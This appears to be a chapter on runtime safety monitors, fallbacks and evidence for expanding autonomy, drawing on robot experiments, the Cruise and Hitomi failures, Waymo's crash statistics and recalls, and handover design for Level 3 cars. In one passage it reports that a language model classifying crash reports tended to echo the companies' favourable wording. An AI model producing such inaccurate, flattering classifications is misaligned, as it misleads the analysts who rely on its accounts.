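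A larger margin also makes the backup brake more often for hazards that the main controller would have handled. One remedy is to calculate the recoverable set for current conditions instead of the worst ones. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, did this for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They calculated in advance which states the backup could recover from for each range of path curvature, which took about 100 minutes of computing per backup. While the robot drove, the monitor estimated the curvature of the path ahead and used only the results that applied to it.

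### Switching back

A monitor with a single threshold can switch between the main controller and the backup many times a second. The backup moves the machine just inside the threshold, then the main controller regains control and moves it out again. This wears out motors and brakes. Switching can also make the machine unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own.

The usual solution, hysteresis, is to set a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away. In the braking example, the backup might take over at 120 metres and keep control until the car has 150 metres of clear road. Nesti and colleagues tested the idea on a pole that a motor had to balance upright. Their monitor calculated an index that was 0 when the pole was perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The backup took over when the index reached 1, and the main controller,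 a neural network, regained control only when it fell to 0.1. After a strong push, the backup steadied the pole and then returned control to the network.

Hysteresis doesn't always matter. Jäger and colleagues tried several return thresholds in simulation and found no consistent effect. They also considered gradually blending the two controllers' commands instead of switching between them, but conflicting commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle into the tree.

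Returning control to the main controller automatically works well after a brief disturbance like a push, but badly after a sensor breaks, because the fault will still be there when the main controller resumes. In Nesti and colleagues' second experiment, which used a wheeled rover, a person had to acknowledge every safety stop before the neural network could drive again.

### Results with learned controllers

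The rover drove along a laboratory corridor about 20 metres long. Its monitor used a laser scanner to measure the distance to walls and obstacles and defined three zones. It limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle one, and stopped the rover in the innermost. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

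The team also simulated a cyberattack that doubled the neural network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, but the monitor limited its speed near the walls and the rover finished the course. The team had made the side zones small to avoid false stops, partly because the network normally could not command more than 1 metre per second. The attack removed that limit, which makes the result less reassuring.

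Jäger and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a safety calculation can be far from reality. Their monitor predicted where the robot would be after the next command and switched to the backup controller if the backup could not recover from there. To test the monitor, they reversed the main controller's steering. Predicting one step of 0.05 seconds ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 metre of its path in 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the calculation, but it was not nearly enough on the real robot.

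| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Times the backup took over | Times the robot broke the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out wheel slip and the delay before the motors responded. Predicting further ahead compensated for this by making the monitor switch earlier, but the team found how far ahead to predict by trial and error, so the original proof no longer applies.

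The team then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, drive the robot around an urban test track. With a prediction of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path in three runs. Excluding switches at the start and end of the track, the backup took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. Three runs are few, and the team had not tested the 0.6-second setting with deliberate faults, although it lies between a setting that had failed and one that had worked.

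A monitor can also help while a controller is learning. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained software to steer a four-legged robot past obstacles. Before each move, a safety filter checked whether the robot would still have room to stop and, if not, changed the command as little as possible. The filter predicted the stopping manoeuvre at 20 moments and checked 120 directions at each. The software reached 90% success in training with 30.6% less experience than the same learning method without a filter.

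On two real-world maps, the robot succeeded in 73.3% and 76.7% of runs, so about a quarter still failed. Cinun and Hu prove that the filter keeps the robot safe, but only in a simplified model where it corrects its course continuously. The tested robot does so only at intervals, and its sensors do not detect everything.

*Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) tested a learned safety filter in 10,000 simulated spacecraft docking attempts. The craft docked in 98.88% of them and collided in under 1%. That is a strong result for a difficult control problem, but a collision rate near 1% would be far too high for a crewed vehicle.

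### Cruise, San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

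In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence of events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The car commands braking and steering |
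| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and records a side impact |
| 1.78 | It stops, with the woman underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | It detects abnormal wheel slip and begins to slow |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet, but her trapped body caused wheel slip, which triggered a separate check that ended it.

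The car had reached a stable stop in its lane, but after only a twentieth of a second it began to pull over because its software chose a supposedly better place to stop. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car was. One of the car's cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them.

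Cruise stated that its car "unavoidably struck her". But according to Exponent's analysis, as Koopman presents it, braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented the impact, even allowing for the time the brakes needed. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. When a client commissions a report, findings against that client are probably more credible, and favourable judgements deserve more caution.

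California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its workforce. The pull-over manoeuvre contributed to this, but Koopman thinks the shutdown happened mainly because Cruise had failed to make clear to regulators that its car had dragged the woman.

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move so soon after a collision because the public had criticized robotaxis for blocking traffic. Waymo's cars later had the opposite problem in the San Francisco blackout, when they waited for remote staff and delayed emergency crews. The case for waiting is much stronger after a collision, because blocking a lane is a minor harm compared with driving over someone. In the Cruise collision, remote staff were also connected within seconds. Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until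 it is clear where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone under the car.

### Hitomi, 2016

Hitomi was an X-ray astronomy satellite that JAXA launched on 17 February 2016. Gizmodo reported its cost as $273 million and IFLScience as $286 million. The satellite broke apart on 26 March, before regular observations began.

The satellite measured its rotation with a gyroscope, which has a small error that changes over time. A star tracker, a camera that recognises stars, supplied the true orientation so the software could estimate and correct this error. After each large turn, the software restarted the error estimate with a setting that let it rise briefly before the star tracker's data brought it down.

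That morning, the star tracker dropped out and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour, so the software calculated that the motionless satellite was rotating. It tried to stop this supposed rotation with the reaction wheels, heavy spinning wheels that turn the craft, which made the satellite start rotating. When the star tracker recovered, its readings differed from the software's calculation by more than 1 degree. The software had a rule to reject such readings as noise, so it discarded the correct data.

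A Sun sensor could have exposed the mistake, but the fault protection did not use it because it might have triggered safe mode unnecessarily. The sensor was accurate only over a narrower range than the satellite's normal pointing angles. The check on the satellite's angle to the Sun instead relied on the software's own calculation. DART's collision avoidance had the same weakness because it used the navigation data that was already wrong.

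Over the next six hours, the wheels absorbed more and more momentum. The magnetic coils that should have slowed them could not work properly because the satellite was in the wrong orientation. Ground stations received data showing an abnormal orientation at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52, but nobody intervened. Shortly after 10:00, the wheels reached their limit and the satellite switched to the safe mode that uses thrusters.

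Slowing such a gentle rotation should have been easy, but the thruster settings were wrong. Four weeks earlier, the satellite had extended a long boom carrying instruments, which changed how its mass was distributed, so a support company calculated new settings. The company's operator, who was doing the task for the first time and without a manual, did not know to convert negative numbers to positive ones before entering them. One employee orally asked another to run a simulation, but no one used it to check the settings. JAXA did not notice this and ordered the upload.

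The thrusters therefore sped up the rotation. JAXA calculated that the solar panels would snap off at about 150 degrees per second and the boom at 90 to 125, depending on the axis. The satellite broke up at about 10:37, roughly half an hour after entering safe mode.

JAXA also found that if the Sun sensor had triggered safe mode once the satellite was more than 30 degrees off, the satellite would have switched to its spare computer, cleared the false estimate and steadied itself with its wheels, without needing its thrusters. At its rate of rotation, this would probably have happened before 6 am.

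### What a fallback needs

The action that is safest in most situations can be harmful when the software is wrong about the situation. Pulling over usually reduces risk, but Cruise's software relied on the same perception system that had just lost track of a pedestrian. A fallback therefore needs either a correct view of the situation or a response that does little harm if that view is wrong. A car that has just hit something should stay still, and a satellite should compare its calculated orientation with an independent measurement. JAXA now wants its spacecraft to check measurements such as the Sun sensor's output or the power from the solar panels when star tracker data is unavailable.

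Fallbacks also need their own tests, because normal operation seldom uses them. Hitomi carried the wrong thruster settings for four weeks without any sign of trouble. JAXA now requires that settings either be verified by engineers before launch or be tested in a simulator before they are sent. Tests should also start from the conditions a failure creates, because a pull-over that works on an empty test track may not work just after a collision.

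A fault that triggers a backup must not also disable it. Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network and the backup in separate partitions of one computer, so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side could not reach the backup. The backup used only the laser scanner, not the camera. But the neural network used the same scanner, so a scanner failure would have affected both.

Backups only help if they don't share the fault. Hitomi's safe mode was designed to switch to a spare computer and thrusters, but this did not protect it from the wrong settings. Kröger and Brettin point to nuclear power stations, where engineers learned to use emergency generators of different designs because identical ones can fail from the same cause. Similarly, a car might have a second, simpler perception system that only checks whether the space around and under the car is clear.

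## How much evidence justifies more autonomy?

A competence-aware car requests more autonomy after one person has repeatedly approved its actions. A company that wants to remove the safety drivers from a fleet needs stronger evidence, because the same software will then drive thousands of cars with nobody aboard to correct it. Most of that evidence comes from miles the cars have already driven, so it is weaker for rare failures in new places than for common failures on familiar roads.

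### Expanding in stages

A robotaxi company usually starts with a safety driver in every car. When the results satisfy the company and any regulator whose permission it needs, the company removes the safety driver in a small area. Later it expands to new cities, faster roads and worse weather. Each stage limits how many people a hidden fault can harm and supplies data for the next decision.

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In Phoenix, its driverless mileage grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

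Waymo did not begin running robotaxis on California's freeways until November 2025 (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). That month, California also extended the company's permit to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). Waymo had not yet announced when it would serve the new areas, so the permit determined where it could operate, and the company chose how quickly to expand within that area.

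Waymo publishes its driverless mileage for each city. The figures up to June 2026 add up to about 271 million miles and range from 92 million in Phoenix to fewer than 9 million in Atlanta.

Tesla is at an earlier stage. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after it launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless miles. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate Tesla's crash rate to check its claim that its technology is safer than human drivers.

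### How far must a car drive without a death?

Suppose a company claims that its cars have fewer than r deaths per mile. If the true rate were exactly r, and every mile carried the same independent risk, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − r)ⁿ. For a very small r, this is almost equal to e^(−rn). A long run without a death supports the claim only if a car that missed the target would probably not have managed it. For a confidence level C, the chance of such a lucky run must be no more than 1 − C:

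e^(−rn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / r

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the American rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testing the rate of less serious events takes much less driving because they are more common.

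| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A single death along the way raises the first distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock point out that the task gets harder as the cars improve, because there are fewer failures to count.

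In 2016 these distances looked unreachable for any test fleet. Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but that wouldn't be conclusive even if no one had died in those miles. The formula assumes that conditions and software stay the same, whereas Waymo added cities and faster roads and repeatedly updated its software. The human rate also includes motorcycles and every type of road, so it is a poor comparison for robotaxis that drove mostly on city streets.

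### Building confidence through limited operation

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose that the company answer an easier question before each stage: how likely is the fleet to get through it without a mishap? If the estimated probability is high enough, the company goes ahead, and the new miles help to justify a larger stage.

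The calculation is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior belief and updates it with evidence. Normally the assessor must give a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only a few facts about the prior belief, and the calculation assumes the worst about the rest. In the simplest version, the assessor gives only the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault.

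For example, suppose engineers are 90% confident that a self-driving truck in a closed mine has no such fault. The truck has completed 10,000 trips without a mishap, and its owner wants to know how safe the next 50,000 will be. If the truck has a fault, its failure rate is unknown. A very high rate would probably have caused a mishap already, while a very low one would do little harm over the next 50,000 trips. The most pessimistic rate is between these, at about one mishap in 27,000 trips. At that rate, a faulty truck would have a 69% chance of completing the first 10,000 trips safely.

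1. The overall chance of a clean trial was 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.69 = 0.969.
2. After the clean trial, the probability that the truck has no fault is 0.90 / 0.969 = 0.929.
3. A faulty truck would have a chance of 0.69⁵, or about 0.16, of completing the next 50,000 trips.
4. The chance of no mishap is therefore 0.929 + 0.071 × 0.16 = 0.94.

The owner can be at least 94% confident about the next 50,000 trips, whatever the true failure rate, if the 90% was justified. Only the ratio between future and past trips matters. The table shows how much prior confidence the owner would need to reach 95% confidence in the next stage.

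| Length of next stage, compared with past operation | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| Half as long | 72% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| 3 times as long | 90% |
| 10 times as long | 93% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

In the last row, the trial adds almost nothing to what the engineers already believed. Large increases in autonomy therefore depend on prior judgement, while small ones can depend largely on experience.

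A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a stage allows five times as much operation as the fleet has already completed, one clean year supports five more years for a fleet of constant size, but only about 17 months if new vehicles join at a steady rate. Doubling production after five years of steady growth would cut the period of confidence from 7.2 years to 5.8, so a company can limit its risk by slowing production.

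Bishop and colleagues consider the method suitable for simple vehicles in controlled places and for the early testing of road cars. Few people would believe that a complex driving system based on machine learning has no faults. An assessor can instead start from confidence that its failure rate is below a small limit, but without further evidence this works only for a short period. A single mishap also reduces the calculated confidence to zero. That is reasonable in early trials, but even an acceptably safe large fleet will eventually have accidents.

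A strong prior belief can also replace too much of the driving evidence. If an assessor is 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than its target, the required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million, but somebody has to justify that 90%.

The records also need to distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that may brake for no reason or fail to brake for a real hazard. If the log counts both failures together, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Interventions are also hard to classify, because a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

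### Evidence for a spacecraft that flies once

A spacecraft rarely repeats a manoeuvre often enough for these statistics to help. If a new lander reaches the ground safely on its first attempt, engineers can reject with 95% confidence only failure rates above 95%.

Perseverance's scheduling software has a longer record. It controlled 656 Martian days without a fault that forced the team back to the old method. The formula gives 95% confidence that such faults occur less than about once in 219 Martian days. Even this bound assumes that all the days were alike and the software did not change, but the team installed a second release during that period.

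Simulation can provide the repeated trials that real operation lacks. According to Bishop and colleagues, the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. About 200 attempts would give a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, which is practical in a simulator but not on a launch pad.

Running a simulation more times doesn't help if it misrepresents something that matters. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket, so a single accurate simulation would have revealed the problem. DART's engineers ran simulations, but their simulated GPS receiver measured speed perfectly, unlike the real one. Space engineers therefore also test on real hardware, such as Perseverance's twin on Earth, which can reveal mistakes in the simulation.

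Mission teams can make the first trials reversible, as the Deep Space 1 and Perseverance teams did by keeping the older method available. Such trials require less statistical confidence because a failure would probably waste a day rather than end the mission. This approach doesn't work for a landing, which has to succeed the first time.

### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), wrote the main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Waymo's cars had 79% fewer injury crashes in that analysis, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Teoh and colleagues at IIHS have since submitted an independent comparison to a journal. Waymo (2026) has published newer figures that cover far more miles.

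| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | State mileage and police-reported crashes | 79% fewer injury crashes |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, to 2024 | Drivers in the same cities and years, without freeways | 68% fewer crashes that a person would report to the police |
| Waymo | 220 million, to March 2026 | Drivers in the same areas and period | 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries |

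The IIHS team could not directly compare crash counts for driverless cars and human drivers. In the years studied, companies had to report even very minor contacts, whereas human drivers report only about half of their crashes. Three researchers therefore read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

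The result applies only to Waymo, and the Waymo and human crashes are not fully comparable. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes occurred on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The team could not adjust for time of day. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of its 64 crashes, so fewer people were at risk of injury.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28% of the driverless crashes in its data injured someone, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so Jang estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. The study could include every company because it compared types of crash rather than crash rates. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were much less likely than human-driven ones to have hit the other vehicle from behind.

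Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from descriptions that the companies themselves wrote. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Its classifications tended to follow the company's wording, so Jang used the contact data for the rear-end result.

None of the cars in the IIHS study had a fatal crash. This is weak evidence of safety, because average human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none. The evidence on serious injuries is stronger. Waymo's figures to June 2026 imply roughly 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where average drivers would have had about 58.

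The choice of baseline is partly a matter of values. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Streetsblog USA (2026) calls it "way too low" a bar. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study that also used a stricter baseline, drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the average driver and 90% fewer than the stricter baseline, so the choice between the two made little difference.

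There is now strong evidence that Waymo has a lower crash rate on city streets, because researchers using different methods and baselines agree on it. No comparable evidence exists for Tesla.

### After a software update or in a new city

Miles driven before an update still count as evidence if the company can show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, which is difficult. Bishop and colleagues explain that if the company succeeds, an assessor can treat the old record as if the new version had produced it, and any error will be on the cautious side.

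Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025 made its cars less safe around school buses. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles the month before the release, but those miles could not have revealed the fault because the release introduced it.

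A new city changes a car's driving conditions even if its software stays the same. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, although this figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. Human crash rates also differ between cities, partly because people report crashes differently.

General skills, such as keeping a safe distance, probably transfer well to a new city. Experience in Phoenix is much weaker evidence that a car can handle another city's flooded roads or school bus routes. A company entering a new city can therefore keep some of its confidence, but it needs more supervised miles in the conditions that differ there.

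### Did the school bus fix work?

Waymo's engineers found the cause of the school bus fault in October 2025, and the company installed an update to correct it between 5 and 17 November. In December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update had raised performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers" (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025)).

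That statement was a new safety claim, and contrary evidence soon appeared. Austin's school district reported five violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not yet have had the correction. But *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that the district recorded at least one more after 17 November, and the NTSB lists others on 12 and 14 January 2026. In the first January case, a remote agent gave the car a wrong answer, so correcting one cause of a failure may leave others in place.

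In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most known incidents had happened after the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters (2026).

The lack of citations is encouraging but weak evidence. A citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it, and few school buses run during the summer holidays. The number of stopped buses the cars met would be more informative. To show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 correct stops in a row with the same software. It gave no such count in its recall report.

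### Narrowing autonomy after an incident

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car failed to stop at an impassable flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the software could slow the car for standing water on faster roads without stopping it. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, and later recalled 3,791 vehicles.

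Waymo narrowed the operational design domain before it had a full remedy, which was sensible because avoiding a flooded road is easier than learning to judge the water's depth. But the first restrictions were not enough, and in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

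Waymo has also raised and lowered its autonomy on freeways twice within a year.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo begins driverless service on California freeways |
| May 2026 | It pauses freeway rides after cars enter construction zones |
| June 2026 | It recalls nearly 3,900 cars |
| July 2026 | It resumes freeway rides |
| 5 November 2026 | Three cars enter a closed construction zone near Burlingame |
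| 6 November 2026 | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are holding back traffic |
| 11 November 2026 | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides elsewhere |

California will lift the ban once Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company is meanwhile testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Waymo has returned to the first stage on freeways, while its driverless service continues on city streets. The IIHS comparison could not have settled whether the cars were ready for freeways, because it covered a period before they drove there without a driver.

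### Criteria for raising and lowering autonomy

Before a company changes a system's autonomy, it should decide what evidence would make it reverse the change. Otherwise, it will be tempted to explain away each failure.

| Evidence | Reason to raise autonomy | Reason to lower autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Enough clean encounters with the relevant situation to support the claimed rate | A failure that would have been very unlikely at the claimed rate |
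| Causes | Engineers can reproduce past failures and show that the correction prevents them | The failure returns after a correction, or nobody can explain it |
| Software | The version that passed the tests is the one that will drive | An update changes the relevant behaviour without new tests |
| Conditions | Trials covered the new roads, speeds and weather | Conditions move outside those in the trials |

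The first criterion can be a number. Suppose a company claims one serious failure per 10 million miles, and the first failure occurs within 500,000 miles. If the claimed rate were correct, the chance of a failure that early would be about 5%. This justifies a restriction while engineers investigate, although it does not disprove the claim.

Lowering autonomy should generally require less evidence than raising it, because an unnecessary restriction usually wastes time and money rather than endangering lives. But it can still make passengers less safe if they switch to human drivers who crash more often, so a restriction should, where possible, cover only the situation that went wrong.

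### Can a good average excuse a repeated failure?

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, when students travel, but Waymo refused. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", Wilkins reports. Peña pointed to Waymo's overall record, saying its cars have one-twelfth as many pedestrian injury crashes as human drivers.

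The refusal has a serious argument behind it. If the cars prevent many injuries and the school bus fault causes few, withdrawing them could make the streets more dangerous overall. Human drivers pass school buses too, as five did in the January incident. Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of state highway safety officials, objects that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deadly record of human drivers (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). But Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, thinks driverless cars should meet a higher standard than human drivers.

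However, the average crash rate is a poor answer to this complaint. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault, so the violations do not appear in that rate. A fleet can repeatedly endanger children and keep an excellent crash record until a car hits a child. The fault is also more predictable than most human errors, because the company knows which situation triggers it and can keep every car out of that situation.

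Waymo's average record is a good reason to let its cars keep driving in Austin, but a weak reason to let them drive past school buses before the company has shown that its fix works. Waymo could have avoided streets with school bus stops during the hours the district named, while still serving the rest of the city.

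## What must a safe change of autonomy satisfy?

Engineers can learn little about a single transfer of control from crash statistics, because the transfer may take ten seconds of an hour's drive. They therefore set requirements for the transfer itself and check that these are met before the system changes its level of autonomy during operation.

### Requirements for a single transfer

| Requirement | Failure it prevents |
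|---|---|
| Entry conditions | Control passes to a sleeping driver, or to software outside its operational design domain |
| One controller with clear authority | Driver and software steer against each other, or neither steers |
| Acknowledgement | The software lets go although the driver has not noticed the request |
| Enough time | The driver acts before understanding the traffic |
| No jump in control commands | The car swerves or brakes sharply as control passes |
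| A defined response to silence | The software waits forever, or lets go anyway |
| A safe route back | Nobody can cancel a transfer that is going wrong |
| A record of events | Investigators cannot establish who was in control |

Real systems have failed to meet several of these requirements. Uber's alert in Tempe came too late for the operator to respond, Hitomi passed control to a backup with the wrong settings, and DART had no way to return control to humans.

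Lawmakers find these requirements hard to put into words. In the autumn of 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments to new UN rules on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The existing text lists contact with the steering wheel as one sign that a driver is ready. The amendments would instead require the driver to be in a physical position to use the controls and to have responded appropriately to the transfer. They would also let the driver look at several areas that matter for driving, rather than one. Both changes are sensible, because a sleeping driver's hand can rest on the wheel, and a driver who checks the mirrors before taking over has a good reason to look away from the road ahead.

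UN Regulation 157 already gives drivers of Level 3 cars at least 10 seconds to take over in most cases. Under the proposed amendments, a car with too little time for a safe takeover would go straight to a minimal risk condition instead of alerting an unprepared driver. The sponsors also want to clarify when a transfer begins. An early notice to get ready would not count as the start.

Control commands can jump if the software gives up control all at once. Suppose a car follows a bend with a radius of 900 metres at 30 metres per second. Staying in the lane takes a sideways acceleration of v²/r = 30²/900 = 1 metre per second squared. If the software releases the wheel while the driver is holding it straight, the car drifts outwards by ½ × 1 × t² metres in t seconds. If the car starts 0.8 metres from the lane marking, it crosses the marking after about 1.3 seconds.

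Under the proposed remedy, the software gradually reduces its steering and braking as the driver takes over, and increases them again if the car starts to respond unsafely. The software remains responsible for safe control until the transfer is complete, however much the driver is already steering, so it is clear who has authority while both are briefly acting on the wheel.

If the driver isn't engaged when the time runs out, the car would cancel the transfer and stop, though it could keep driving if the driver had requested the transfer. Either way, it would have to tell the driver promptly that the transfer had ended and why.

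### How a car can end up with nobody driving

In a simplified Level 3 car, the software can be driving, requesting a takeover, or off. The person in the driver's seat can be driving or riding, so there are six combinations.

| Software | Person is riding | Person is driving |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Normal automated driving | The person is overriding the software |
| Requesting a takeover | The car drives on while it waits | Brief overlap |
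| Off | Nobody is driving | Normal manual driving |

Suppose the designers treat any firm push on the wheel after a transition demand as a takeover. The following sequence is then possible:

1. The software is driving, and the person is reading with headphones on.
2. The lane markings disappear and the software issues a transition demand, which the person doesn't notice.
3. The person bends down to pick up a pen, and a knee pushes the wheel.
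4. The software registers a takeover and switches off.

The software has now recorded the person as the driver, while the person thinks the car is still driving itself. This is the bottom-left cell of the table, and the mismatch may last until the car leaves the road.

To prevent this route, whoever is in control must keep it until the other has deliberately confirmed taking it. For example, the software might switch off only after the driver has pressed two buttons on the wheel while looking at the road. In the table, the software can then reach "off" only in the right-hand column. This rule creates a short overlap in which both are driving, which is much safer than a gap in which neither is. However, the software can never switch off if the driver never confirms, so the car must be able to stop by itself.

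A car can also enter the bottom-left cell from the right. This happens when a driver presses the button to start automated driving and lets go of the wheel, but the feature rejects the request because the car is outside its operational design domain. Under the same rule, the driver should keep driving until the car confirms that it has taken over. Software cannot force a person to follow that rule, so the designers need a rejection signal that nobody could mistake for acceptance, and a response in case the driver lets go anyway.

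### How engineers check a transfer

A hazard analysis comes first because it shows what to test. In one widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, engineers list every control action and work out how each could cause harm. For the action "the software releases the controls", the analysis might begin like this:

| How the action goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| It does not happen when needed | The driver steers around a fallen load, and the software holds the wheel |
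| It happens when it is unsafe | The software lets go while the driver is asleep |
| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software lets go before the driver confirms |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The steering fades out so slowly that the driver has to fight it in the next bend |

Engineers can then run a model checker on the mode logic, the part of the software that determines who is in control. The checker searches for any sequence of events that leads to a forbidden state, such as the bottom-left cell. A person can check six combinations by hand, but 20 yes-or-no variables produce more than a million.

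There is good evidence that model checking finds errors, particularly those that depend on timing. Freed reports in *Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems* that an analysis of Remote Agent's executive found five such errors that extensive testing had missed. NASA researchers later ran a controlled experiment on the software of a test rover called K9, comparing model checking and two other kinds of analysis with ordinary testing. Each of the three had its own advantages over testing. The researchers then combined two of the methods. The model checker generated every possible plan up to a certain size, and a monitor checked whether the rover's software carried out each plan correctly.

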